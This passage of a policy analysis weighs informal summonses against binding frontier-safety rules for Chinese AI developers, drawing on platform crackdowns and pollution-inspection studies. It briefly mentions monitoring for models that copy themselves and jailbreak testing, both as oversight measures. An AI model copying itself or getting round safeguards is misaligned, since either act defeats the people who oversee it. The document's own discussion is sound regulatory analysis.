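| Withhold a dangerous flagship model | 1 billion | 0.1 | 5 billion | 500 million | No |
| Withhold it, with better detection | 1 billion | 0.3 | 5 billion | 1.5 billion | Yes |

The company does not withhold the model, even though the sanction is ten times as large as the one for labelling. To change its decision, officials would have to raise the sanction above 10 billion yuan at the same detection rate, or raise the detection rate above 0.2 with the same sanction.

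The model also suggests why a campaign might permanently change how companies label content but not how they release AI models. Labelling costs the company so little that it continues until the chance of detection falls below 0.04, but withholding an AI model stops being worthwhile once that chance falls below 0.2. If a campaign raises the chance to 0.3 for three months and it then returns to 0.1, a developer could wait and release the AI model in the fourth month.

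Uncertainty about punishment weakens deterrence further. If a developer thinks the state will spare a national champion half the time, the expected sanction falls to 2.5 billion yuan. Even with a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is then only 750 million yuan, and the developer releases the model.

The earlier example of a developer choosing between a one-month delay and the risk of a six-month freeze assumed officials would know if the developer refused. If they have only a 10% chance of finding out, a developer that refuses loses an average of 0.6 months even if detection always leads to a freeze, so it is better off refusing.

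The model's most important omission is a company's own wish for safety. If the developer in the second row values avoiding a disaster at 600 million yuan, its net cost of withholding falls to 400 million, and it complies even if detection does not improve. MiniMax's decision to hold back some capabilities and DeepSeek's new risk policy suggest that such motives exist, though both companies also have reputations to protect. Liu, reporting on DeepSeek's policy, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

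People also follow rules for reasons other than fear of punishment. Zhang discusses Tom Tyler's finding that people obey the law when they trust the authorities' procedures, and Richard McAdams's theory that law helps people coordinate. Coordination would matter if officials asked every developer for the same delay.

Finally, the model assumes that the developer already knows its product is dangerous. But a developer that fears a bad test result may choose not to test thoroughly, because such a result would make a release harder to justify. This may happen even though testing costs far less than withholding a flagship product.

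### Whether agencies could learn to test

Supporters of informal pressure can reply that the state could raise the chance of detection by testing models itself. It did something similar for apps. Engineers told Jing and colleagues that the industry ministry had the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology build its own review platform. Agencies also began to inspect the ready-made software components inside apps, which app developers had treated as black boxes. Two engineers said this worked, and that many component suppliers now try to comply.

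China has some of the expertise to do this for AI. The academy has already tested code-writing models for cyber risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an analysis of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute, according to Elmgren and colleagues. The state-led benchmark that Chen described in July 2026 could add tests for catastrophic risks. But as of October 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget and was not set up to do significant evaluations.

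This reply is good, but it concedes much of the sceptics' argument. To raise detection from 0.1 to 0.3 and keep it there, an agency would need permanent specialists, secure computers and regular access to unreleased models, including those that developers use only internally. A three-month campaign could help pay for the equipment, but the agency would still need the specialists for each new model. It would find dangers through testing, and could then use a summons to deliver its demands.

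Sceptics have to concede that, in the model, better detection is enough to make the developer withhold its flagship, even without a larger sanction. An agency that could test AI models well might therefore get results from a summons, provided it could see them before release.

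## The case for binding rules first, with informal pressure in support

Supporters of a third position favor a rule requiring every developer to give officials that early look at its models, instead of having officials ask each developer for it. They want China to write down what a frontier developer must test, report and do, and to summon only the developers that fall short.

The weakness of the summons clauses is a good argument for putting binding rules first. Officials generally can't punish a company for ignoring a talk, only for neglecting some other duty. A developer that never tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons has neglected no duty, because no rule required the test.

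James Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for such duties in a paper on frontier safety policies, presented in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They address what the rules should contain, and the supporting role for summonses is added here.

### Fitting frontier safety into emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test new frontier models for catastrophic risks and maintain a frontier safety policy. A company could not register a generative AI service without doing both. They define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan.

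The analyst Holden Karnofsky called such policies "if-then" commitments and argued that they let people prepare without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. That is useful in a government where some agencies promote AI and others police it.

The proposal's structure comes from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency work into four phases. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents, and TC260 adopted them in its guidelines for AI incidents.

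In the prevention and preparedness phase, a developer would announce which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what level of each would trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. In the monitoring and early warning phase, it would run the tests at set intervals. Some tests would check the model for dangerous knowledge, and others would give it long tasks to carry out by itself. "Uplift" studies would measure how much the model adds to what people can do with their existing tools. Companies would also watch for suspicious requests, and data centre operators would look for signs that a model was copying itself.

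Response and recovery begin after something has gone wrong. A company might suspend access to the model, then investigate without assigning blame so that its staff speak honestly. Zhang and colleagues care more about the earlier phases, and compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Developers of open-weight models have little choice but to focus on those earlier phases, since they can't recall the weights.

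A recent example also gives reason to distrust voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A rule binding every Chinese developer would ease those problems within China, though Chinese companies would still worry about American competitors.

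Zhang and colleagues leave open who should set the thresholds. California makes each large developer publish its own framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. China could copy this, or prescribe safeguards for each level of danger. The Californian approach is easier to write into law, but a developer could choose thresholds that its models will never reach, so the regulator would need the power to reject a weak framework.

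They concede that safety policies work best against dangers that people can anticipate and measure. The policies also depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word. Companies that audit themselves may under-report, and a government-led system may become rigid.

### What filing covers

Zhang and colleagues build on the filing process because developers already need approval through it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, requires a provider to register its model and pass a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This clearly covers general-purpose chatbots open to the public.

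Under GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard of April 2025, the provider has to document that it trained the model on compliant data and followed the rules on data annotation. It also needs a sound plan for monitoring the service after launch. The model must then pass an assessment covering 31 risks.

The 31 risks fall into five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The standard turns the broad goals of the Interim Measures into criteria an assessor can test, some with numerical pass marks.

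Weapons and loss of control are not among the five areas. TC260 came closer in a February 2024 draft, where it told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues see the draft as a precedent for their proposal, but it is a slightly discouraging one, because TC260 had these dangers in mind and still settled on an assessment without catastrophic-risk tests.

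The filing requirement also applies only to public services, so a developer that uses a new model only internally has nothing to file. The same may be true of a developer that only posts a model's weights online, because whoever builds a chatbot from those weights provides the service.

Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba, argue in a *Science* article that exempting research and open-sourcing helps innovation, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. But they also mention "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggest "a more cautious approach" at the frontier.

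Leading developers usually run chatbots as well, so the CAC probably sees some version of most models. But that version runs behind the company's filters and may differ from the one people download.

### Whether the release gate could stop a dangerous model

According to Hogue-Spears, the "release gate" for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos is already built. That claim is largely right about the legal mechanism. The Interim Measures already make a public launch depend on a security assessment, and a standard sets out the details of that assessment. TC260 could therefore add catastrophic risks to that standard without waiting for the legislature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing frontier risk tests and report the results.

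The assessment would have to work differently, though. A model does well on a content test by refusing forbidden requests, but a dangerous-capability test has to establish what the model could do if someone bypassed its refusals. Assessors would need a version of the model without safeguards and experts to judge its answers, and someone would have to decide what level of capability is too high.

Chinese evaluators have less practice at evaluating frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

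Some models may also never undergo official review before release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider releasing them an unacceptable risk. But the releases don't show whether officials examined the models for dangerous capabilities at all.

To cover such releases, a rule could require developers, whether or not they offer a service, to submit test results before they publish the weights of any model above a set capability level. China may be moving this way. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The export controls that China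 drafted in October 2026 also concern what developers may share abroad.

China already has a rule that might cover internal use. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes measures on AI ethics review that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had called for committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase removed from the final text.

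This review takes place before the work begins, so it could cover a model that is never offered to the public. But a company's own committee may be reluctant to stop the company's most important project. When the measures came out, standards bodies were also still planning the guidance on how to assess risks. A regulator could add frontier tests to the review, but the measures don't yet guarantee them.

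### Which rules bind

By early December 2026 China had plenty of documents on AI safety, but few of them bound developers.

| Instrument | Status | Does it bind developers? | Does it address catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | In force since 2023 | Yes, if they offer a public service | No specific test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Published in April 2025 | Not formally, but filing relies on it | Not among the 31 risks |
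| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | No new duties | Only general language on AI risk |
| AI ethics review measures | Final text in April 2026 | Yes | Possibly, through project reviews |
| Rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Yes, if they offer emotional companionship | No |
| TC260 emergency guidelines | Published in September 2025 | No | Brief references to cyberattacks |
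| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Under construction in July 2026 | No | None among its stated dimensions |
| Lifecycle safety standards | Announced in November 2026 | Not yet | Loss of control is a stated concern |
| AI law | In preparation | Not yet | Undecided |

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law gives developers no new duties because it is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which sets out what the state will do.

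The industry ministry's benchmark may add little to filing. Chen reported that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 also lists 31 risks in five categories, which suggests that the benchmark follows it. If so, the benchmark will mostly give the ministry a better way to measure what the filing assessment already covers. Its planned tests of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, would still be useful for frontier safety.

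The lifecycle standards are more promising because they would cover development as well as deployment. Officials also plan to review them regularly and revise outdated parts, according to AiSeek. The standards could draw on TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version had more than 30 measures for different stages. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, one of these was a way to return to an earlier version of a model during research and development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that a third version followed in September 2026.

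Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, also consists mostly of guidance. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Agencies first issued warnings. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China. The committee also published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next year or two.

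The AI law is furthest from completion. In May 2026 the State Council's legislative plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law, but the legislature's plan provided only for the responsible bodies to research and draft one, with deliberation to follow "as circumstances allow". In July the state planning agency promised to speed up the law, the news site IT之家 (2026) reported. It made a similar promise in November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

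Scholars have produced three draft laws in the meantime. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment. The Nanjing University draft is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. Cities and provinces are also legislating on AI, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes their efforts as groundwork for future safety rules. Lawmakers could also amend an existing statute to require testing for catastrophic risks. In November 2026 they were considering amendments to 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026).

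### How fast a binding rule can work

China's rules on human-like AI show that a formal rule can change products within months. A draft appeared in December 2025, the CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require providers to intervene in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts.

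Companies acted before the deadline. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let users build assistants, tutors and role-playing characters with fixed personalities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July. Qwen announced the next day that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Stanciuc mentions no summons or fine.

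The feature closed about seven months after the draft rule, and Doubao's announcement came 12 weeks after the final text. A formal CAC rule with a firm deadline can therefore work quickly, at least when the product is easy to see. Anyone could open Doubao and check whether the feature was still there. Closing it probably cost ByteDance much less than withholding a flagship model would cost a frontier developer.

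The companies may also have closed more than they had to. The final rules exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants, but Qwen planned to take its broader agent functions offline by 15 July. Closing everything may have been simpler than working out which characters the rules covered. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments", so the rules may not have been the only reason.

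The agencies had softened the text before any of this. The draft covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over in high-risk conversations. The final version has a narrower scope and calls for "necessary intervention measures" instead. A frontier safety rule could be weakened somewhat in the same way, since developers would have more money at stake.

A testing duty has to be written only once and then applies to every later model. Seven months is too long to wait for a new rule if a dangerous model is due out next week, but a rule already in force would require the developer to submit its test results before publishing the weights. A summons, by contrast, depends on somebody at the CAC hearing about those results in time.

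### Slow laws and selective enforcement

The obvious objection is that formal law in China is slow and that officials enforce it selectively. AI legislation has indeed been slow. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both indicated that it was on the way, but it is still in preparation. Two state media articles in April 2026 argued against a unified law as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

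Supporters of binding rules can reply that China doesn't have to wait for a comprehensive law. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng recommends starting with rules for particular fields and passing a unified law when conditions are right. Zhi also wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from agency rules into higher-level law, to give them more authority and improve enforcement. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan similarly argues that AI legislation is advancing through changes to existing laws. The CAC could therefore add a testing requirement to its own rules first, and the legislature could strengthen it later.

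Selective enforcement is a harder objection to binding rules. Van Rooij describes periods of lax enforcement under existing formal laws, and in 2024 Angela Zhang described lenient enforcement of written AI rules. Summonses have the same problem, since officials choose whom to call in. But a written duty has an advantage even when enforcement is inconsistent, because it is easy to see when a required report is missing.

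The earlier model of compliance can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Suppose a proper set of tests costs 20 million yuan, and the penalty for not filing results costs a developer 500 million. Officials notice a missing report 90% of the time but let off half the offenders they catch. The expected loss from not filing is still 225 million yuan, so the developer files.

The developer might instead file a poor test. If that costs 5 million yuan, the developer saves 15 million. If officials recognise 10% of poor tests and again punish half the offenders, the expected loss is 25 million, so testing properly is still worthwhile. If they recognise only 5%, the expected loss falls to 12.5 million and cheating becomes profitable. A written duty can therefore get developers to file reports even when enforcement is weak, but the reports will be honest only if competent people check them.

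Courts might make up for some of what officials overlook. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to liability for software-based generative AI. A claimant must therefore show fault as well as harm. A published testing standard could make fault easier to show, because the claimant could point to a test that the developer skipped. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

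Once officials have an honest test result, they no longer need to find the danger themselves. They can summon the developer, ask what it will do about the result, and withhold approval if the answer is inadequate. They could also call in a developer whose report is late or contradicts outside tests. If a danger appears that no rule covers, officials could still begin with a summons and write the rule afterwards.

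## How quickly platform firms complied, and how long it lasted

All three positions depend on what companies do after officials call them in. Frontier developers have little public record of responding to such summonses, but China's internet platforms have a long one, because regulators forced changes on them from November 2020 to July 2023. Some of those platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, now build leading AI models.

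Platforms sometimes first responded to a summons within a day, but finishing the change could take years, and some companies later resumed their old practices. A regulator that judges a summons only by the first response will therefore overestimate how well it worked.

### Thirty-four pledges in three days

On 10 April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominance in online retail. Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* traces the case to a dawn raid the previous December. Three days after the fine, the regulator, together with the CAC and the tax authority, summoned 34 of the country's largest internet companies. According to Caixin's *Beijing to Big Tech* (2021), officials told them to inspect themselves, correct any violations and promise to obey the law. Companies still breaking the rules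 after a month would face "severe punishment".

The regulator published the first 12 pledges the next day. CGTN's *China's Big Techs pledge compliance after Alibaba's anti-trust $2.8b fine* (2021) reported that the companies, including Baidu, JD.com and ByteDance, promised to stop "pick one out of two", the practice of forcing merchants to sell on only one platform. All 34 pledges were public by that Friday, according to Caixin's *China's Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms' Vows of Virtue* (2021).

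The companies made their pledges within three days, but a pledge takes little effort to write. They had a month to inspect themselves, so pledges made that early can hardly have reflected what the inspections found. The pledges also don't show whether exclusivity ended, because a platform can drop the exclusivity clause from its contracts and still push a merchant down the search results for selling elsewhere.

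Officials have since summoned some of the same companies again. In 2026, Beijing regulators summoned 12 platforms over practices they said harmed merchants and misled consumers, according to Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies*. At least four of them, JD.com, Meituan, Qunar and Trip.com, were among the original 34 listed in KrASIA's *After fining Alibaba, China turns scrutiny to 33 more big tech companies*. That February, the national market regulator had also summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba and Tencent, about their promotions. CMS's *China regulatory update* suggests the reason may have been the cash gifts companies were using to promote their AI apps before the Lunar New Year.

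The 2021 pledges were broad commitments to obey the law and compete fairly. Five years later, regulators still thought some of the same companies were mistreating merchants, though these summonses don't prove that any of them broke a promise about exclusivity.

### Ant Group's 32 months

In November 2020, regulators summoned the leaders of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate and the operator of the payment app Alipay. Within days, the company's stock market listing, which would have been the world's largest, was halted. Whatever the political motives, the state showed that it could stop a huge transaction quickly.

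Changing Ant took much longer. In April 2021, it began restructuring into a financial holding company under stricter supervision, according to China Daily. It also had to disconnect its payment service from its lending products. In January 2023, 26 months after the first summons, Ant and 13 other platform companies said they had largely finished their rectification.

On 7 July 2023, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan and Tencent 2.99 billion (Bloomberg, 2023). Ant and its affiliates had committed violations in areas including corporate governance, consumer protection and payments, according to SHINE's *Ant Group fined while financial regulators acknowledge progress in rectification*. Regulators said that the platforms had resolved most of the prominent problems, but Ant still had to work out how to get a financial holding company licence, which was central to its restructuring, according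 to Caixin's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023).

Deep change at Ant was slow even though the state had strong leverage. Ant could not revive its listing or get the licence without the state's approval, and few companies have been so exposed to their regulators. Some of the delay may have come from the regulators, who had to decide what they wanted Ant to become.

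### Opening WeChat to rivals

WeChat, Tencent's messaging app with more than a billion users, began blocking direct access to Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in 2013 and later did the same to ByteDance's video app Douyin. In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a six-month clean-up and told 25 technology companies to review themselves for problems including pop-ups, data collection and link blocking, according to Caixin's *Chinese Internet Firms Told to Tear Down Walls That Block Links* (2021).

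At a meeting on 9 September, the ministry told Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others that from 17 September they must stop blocking external links, Yicai Global's *China Tells Internet Platforms to Stop Blocking Links to Rival Services* reported. Caixin's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Rivals' Links as China App Walls Crumble* (2021), however, said it was uncertain what officials wanted the companies to do and by when. Alibaba said it would "fully comply", while Tencent promised to make changes "in phases", according to South China Morning Post's *Big Tech competition in China will be reshaped*.

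Tencent met the deadline on 17 September by letting WeChat users open Taobao and Douyin links, but only in one-to-one chats. Caixin's *China's Assault on Big Tech's Walled Gardens* (2021) reported that Tencent cited security concerns for excluding group chats and Moments, the app's social feed. Tencent announced a further opening on 29 November, which RADII's *Popular Chinese Super App WeChat Ends 'War on External Links'* treated as the end of the dispute.

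KrASIA's *Taobao integrates WeChat Pay, signaling new era for Chinese e-commerce* describes how Tencent opened up to smaller Alibaba services, such as the food delivery app Ele.me, but took longer with Taobao. Taobao did not accept WeChat Pay until September 2024, three years after the ministry's deadline. Li (2024) called this the first meaningful connection between the two platforms in 11 years.

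By then the companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Both were growing fast in 2021 and could keep each other out without much harm to their own business. Caixin's *Alibaba to Allow Taobao Shoppers to Check Out Through WeChat Pay* (2024) attributes their later cooperation to economic necessity as well as encouragement from regulators, so the 2021 order was only part of the cause.

Tencent still decides which links WeChat users can open. In February 2026 it blocked promotional links from Alibaba's AI app Qwen, according to the investor site Futu in *Doubao's entry has made the Spring Festival AI competition*. Tencent had already acted against a promotion for its own AI app, Yuanbao, so it may have been enforcing an ordinary rule against spam rather than blocking rivals again.

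### App inspections with five-day deadlines

In the industry ministry's app privacy campaigns, app stores removed roughly one app for every thousand that the ministry reviewed. The low rate could mean that most apps were lawful, that developers fixed the problems in time, or that the reviewers missed many violations.

The short deadlines probably affected what developers fixed. Five days is long enough to switch off a feature or rewrite a privacy notice, but not to rebuild an app whose advertising income depends on the data it collects. Some companies complied only until they passed the review, then switched features back on.

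### What the speed shows

| Case | Demand | Deadline | First visible action | Completion | Later relapse | Formal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 platforms, April 2021 | Inspect themselves, correct violations and publish pledges | One month | 12 pledges the next day | All pledges within three days; the end of exclusivity is harder to confirm | Officials summoned several again in 2026, over other practices | Alibaba's fine, three days before |
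| Ant Group, from November 2020 | Restructure as a supervised financial company | None made public | Restructuring under way from April 2021 | Largely finished by January 2023, with a licence still outstanding that July | None clear | 7.12 billion yuan, at the end |
| Link blocking, September 2021 | Stop blocking rivals' links | Eight days after the meeting | Links opened in one-to-one chats on the day | Partial; Taobao accepted WeChat Pay three years later | WeChat blocked some AI promotions in 2026, including Tencent's own | Alibaba's fine, five months before and from another regulator |
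| App inspections, from 2019 | Fix privacy violations | As little as five business days | Corrected apps, or removal | No clear end, because apps keep changing | Some companies switched features back on | Public naming and removal |

The pledges were the fastest response. They took little effort, anyone could see whether a company had made one, and the companies had just watched Alibaba receive a record fine. Because all three factors encouraged speed, the case can't show which mattered most.

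Officials could easily spot violations by Tencent, because anyone with a phone could check whether WeChat opened a Taobao link. Tencent still opened only part of the app to outside links on the day of the deadline, because traffic inside WeChat was central to its business. Ant faced far more pressure than Tencent did over links, and took years to comply. In these four cases, how much the change would hurt the firm's business predicts the delay better than how visible the violation was or how strong the threat was, although four cases are too few to settle the matter.

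Vague orders also make it easier for a company to claim compliance. Tencent could say it had obeyed on 17 September, because the ministry had not publicly defined how open WeChat had to be. A developer ordered to "test for dangerous capabilities" could similarly run one inexpensive biology test by the deadline, cite security as the reason for keeping the results private, and promise to run the rest in phases.

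Some frontier safety demands resemble the pledges. A developer could publish a safety policy within days, especially if it copied the template that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. Asking a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop publishing its strongest models' weights is more like asking Tencent to open WeChat, because open release is a large part of how these companies attract users. Officials could postpone one release quickly, as they stopped Ant's listing, but a permanent change in release policy would probably take much longer.

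### How long summonses and inspections last

Researchers have measured persistence mainly in pollution control, where sensors record what happens after officials leave. The closest match to a company summons is the environment ministry's practice of summoning officials from cities that pollute too much or neglect their environmental duties. *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System* (Jin, Sumaila and colleagues, 2021) studied 48 of these summonses between 2014 and 2020 using regression discontinuity, which compares readings just before and just after a cut-off date and assumes that little else changes so quickly.

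The air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, fell by about 46 points in a comparison of the four weeks on either side of the cut-off. A comparison of the 26 weeks on either side found no statistically significant improvement. The paper's text describes the 26-week estimates as negative, which would mean cleaner air, but its table shows an index about 10 points higher. Five of the 48 summonses were the second for the same city, which suggests that the first had not solved the problem.

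The 46-point fall is probably too large. Jin and colleagues set the cut-off for each city at the day, up to ten days after the summons, when its air improved. Choosing the date this way builds some improvement into the result. In their simpler model, which used the date of the summons itself, the immediate fall was about 3.5 points. Because each day's pollution carries over into the next, that would build up to about 8 points if the effect continued. Air quality also improved about as much in cities summoned over something other than air pollution as in the rest. That could mean officials became more careful about everything, or that the method picked up spells of good weather.

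Stronger evidence comes from the central government's environmental inspections. Between the end of 2015 and late 2017, the government sent inspectors to each province for about a month. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) compared the timing of these visits with frequent sulphur dioxide readings at coal power plants. Pollution fell by 25 to 27% while the inspectors were there and returned to its earlier level within about two months after they left.

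During the inspections, the plants used short-term measures and generated less electricity. Afterwards they generated more than they had before the inspections, and pollution came back. Karplus and Wu reasoned that if managers had lacked know-how, the inspections would have taught them something and pollution would have stayed down. The managers evidently knew how to cut pollution but lacked a reason to continue.

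Automatic monitors recorded air quality throughout, so the central government could presumably see pollution rising again. Plants that answered to the central government relapsed fastest, even though it had ordered the inspections. This complicates the sceptics' argument about detection, because even perfect monitoring achieves nothing if officials ignore the violations they see. The public was also invited to complain, and plants that drew complaints cleaned up more during the visit but relapsed sooner.

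City-level results are less bleak. In *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) followed 285 cities from 2013 to 2019. The inspections lowered the air quality index by only about 2.7 points, against an average of 79.5, and the estimate was only weakly significant. Pollution rebounded in the first month after the inspectors left, but from the second month to the twelfth, sulphur dioxide and coarse dust stayed below their earlier levels, while nitrogen dioxide and ozone mostly did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that local officials keep working on dust and sulphur dioxide because people can see the dust and smell the sulphur dioxide, and so complain about them.

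The two studies seem to disagree about sulphur dioxide. Perhaps the power plants relapsed while smaller polluters closed for good, but neither study tests that. Another study, *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. The findings are much more consistent about the quick improvement than about how long it lasted.

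Some campaigns have lasting effects. Cities that China regulated for the 2008 Beijing Olympics cut their air pollution index by about 16 points relative to other cities during the Games, and about 60% of that gain remained four years later. The government had tied air quality to the careers of city leaders, who had years to prepare and a fixed deadline. A regulator can't easily recreate those conditions for every AI model.

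### When companies expect inspectors to return

Repeated campaigns may work better than a single one. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) examined 16,870 yearly records of industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the central inspections, firms that produced a larger share of their city's industrial output broke air pollution limits more often, probably because local officials didn't want to upset them. Afterwards, when firms expected the inspectors to come back, the coefficient for this link fell from 0.066 to 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

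The result is about the gap between powerful firms and others, so it doesn't show how far violations fell overall. It also covers only two years after the inspections began in earnest, and inspections continued through much of the first. But the link was also insignificant in 2018, between two waves of inspections, which suggests that the prospect of another inspection was enough to restrain powerful firms.

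Shen and colleagues also describe a case close to a company summons. Laoganma, which makes a famous chilli sauce in Guizhou province, gave off greasy fumes that neighbours had complained about for years. To attract the company, the local government had paid for its pollution control and signed a contract restricting inspections. When the central team arrived in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days.

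The team summoned Laoganma four times that year. The city government summoned it again in September, and in November the provincial environment department summoned it and set a deadline. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem eventually by adopting new technology and moving a factory. Summonses can produce an expensive, lasting change, but this change took at least six summonses from three levels of government and a central team that overrode the company's local protectors.

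### What carries over to AI developers

Pollution studies can't give a reliable number for how long an AI developer would stay careful. In the study of environmental summonses, officials called in city leaders, whose promotions depend on their superiors. A developer's managers answer to investors and customers as well. Developers also need state approval for launches, while a power plant that is already running doesn't need such approval each month.

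A developer's relapse would also be much harder to detect than a power plant's. Power plants relapsed even under continuous monitoring, so there is little reason to expect a developer that nobody monitors to do better, unless it cares about safety for its own sake.

Temporary compliance can be worth more in AI than in pollution control. If a factory cleans up for a month, people get a month of cleaner air. If a developer delays a model that is good at hacking, the repairs that software companies make in the meantime remain after the release. A short delay helps less with a model that helps people make biological weapons. It mostly postpones the danger, because people can't be made resistant to those weapons in a month.

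If a developer's extra care faded within two months, as it did at the power plants, and the developer released a major model every three months, the effect of a summons over one model would wear off before the next release. The CAC would have to call the company in again for each release. This is feasible because there are so few frontier developers, and it is much easier than sending inspectors back to thousands of factories.

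When firms expect officials to return, permanent compliance measures can also become worth buying. Karplus and Wu note that the inspections were short compared with the time permanent equipment takes to pay for itself, so plants had reason to choose temporary fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent safety testing team costs a developer 60 million yuan over three years, while hiring outsiders to prepare a test costs 10 million per summons. A developer that expects one or two summonses will hire the outsiders. One that expects officials to ask for results before each of its next 12 releases will build the team, because outsiders would cost 120 million.

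## What the AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 asked of model developers

A developer has reason to build a permanent testing team only if officials keep asking for test results. In its notices for the 2025 and 2026 Qinglang campaigns on AI, the CAC mostly made demands about filing, labels and harmful content. A few demands came close to frontier safety, but neither year's published demands included a test of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

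### Three months in 2025

The CAC launched the first campaign on 30 April 2025. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, the first phase dealt with the technology at its source. The CAC wanted illegal AI applications removed, AI-generated content labelled, and platforms' detection of that content improved. The second phase targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025).

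By late June, the first phase had removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content, shut down nearly 3,700 accounts and dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) lists cloned voices, swapped faces and inadequate labels among the targets.

Shanghai's campaign seems to account for most of these totals. TechNode (2025) reported on 12 June that it had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. If Shanghai and the CAC counted the same way, the city accounted for about 85% of the content and three-quarters of the products. Its regulator had given orders to Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, so the national total may depend heavily on what a few big platforms deleted.

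Local offices also acted against developers. In June, Guangdong officials summoned six AI app developers and ordered them to take corrective measures for offering services without first completing the compliance procedures, according to MLex's *Guangdong AI developers summoned amid China's nationwide crackdown on AI misuse* (2025). Shanghai penalised three AI apps for a similar failure, and Zhejiang made app stores remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

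A summons is well suited to missing filings, because an official can find them by comparing the apps on offer with the list of filed services. The list had 346 services in March 2025, according to The Next Web. By the end of October 2026 it had 1,245, and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The campaigns probably led some companies to file, but the industry was growing anyway.

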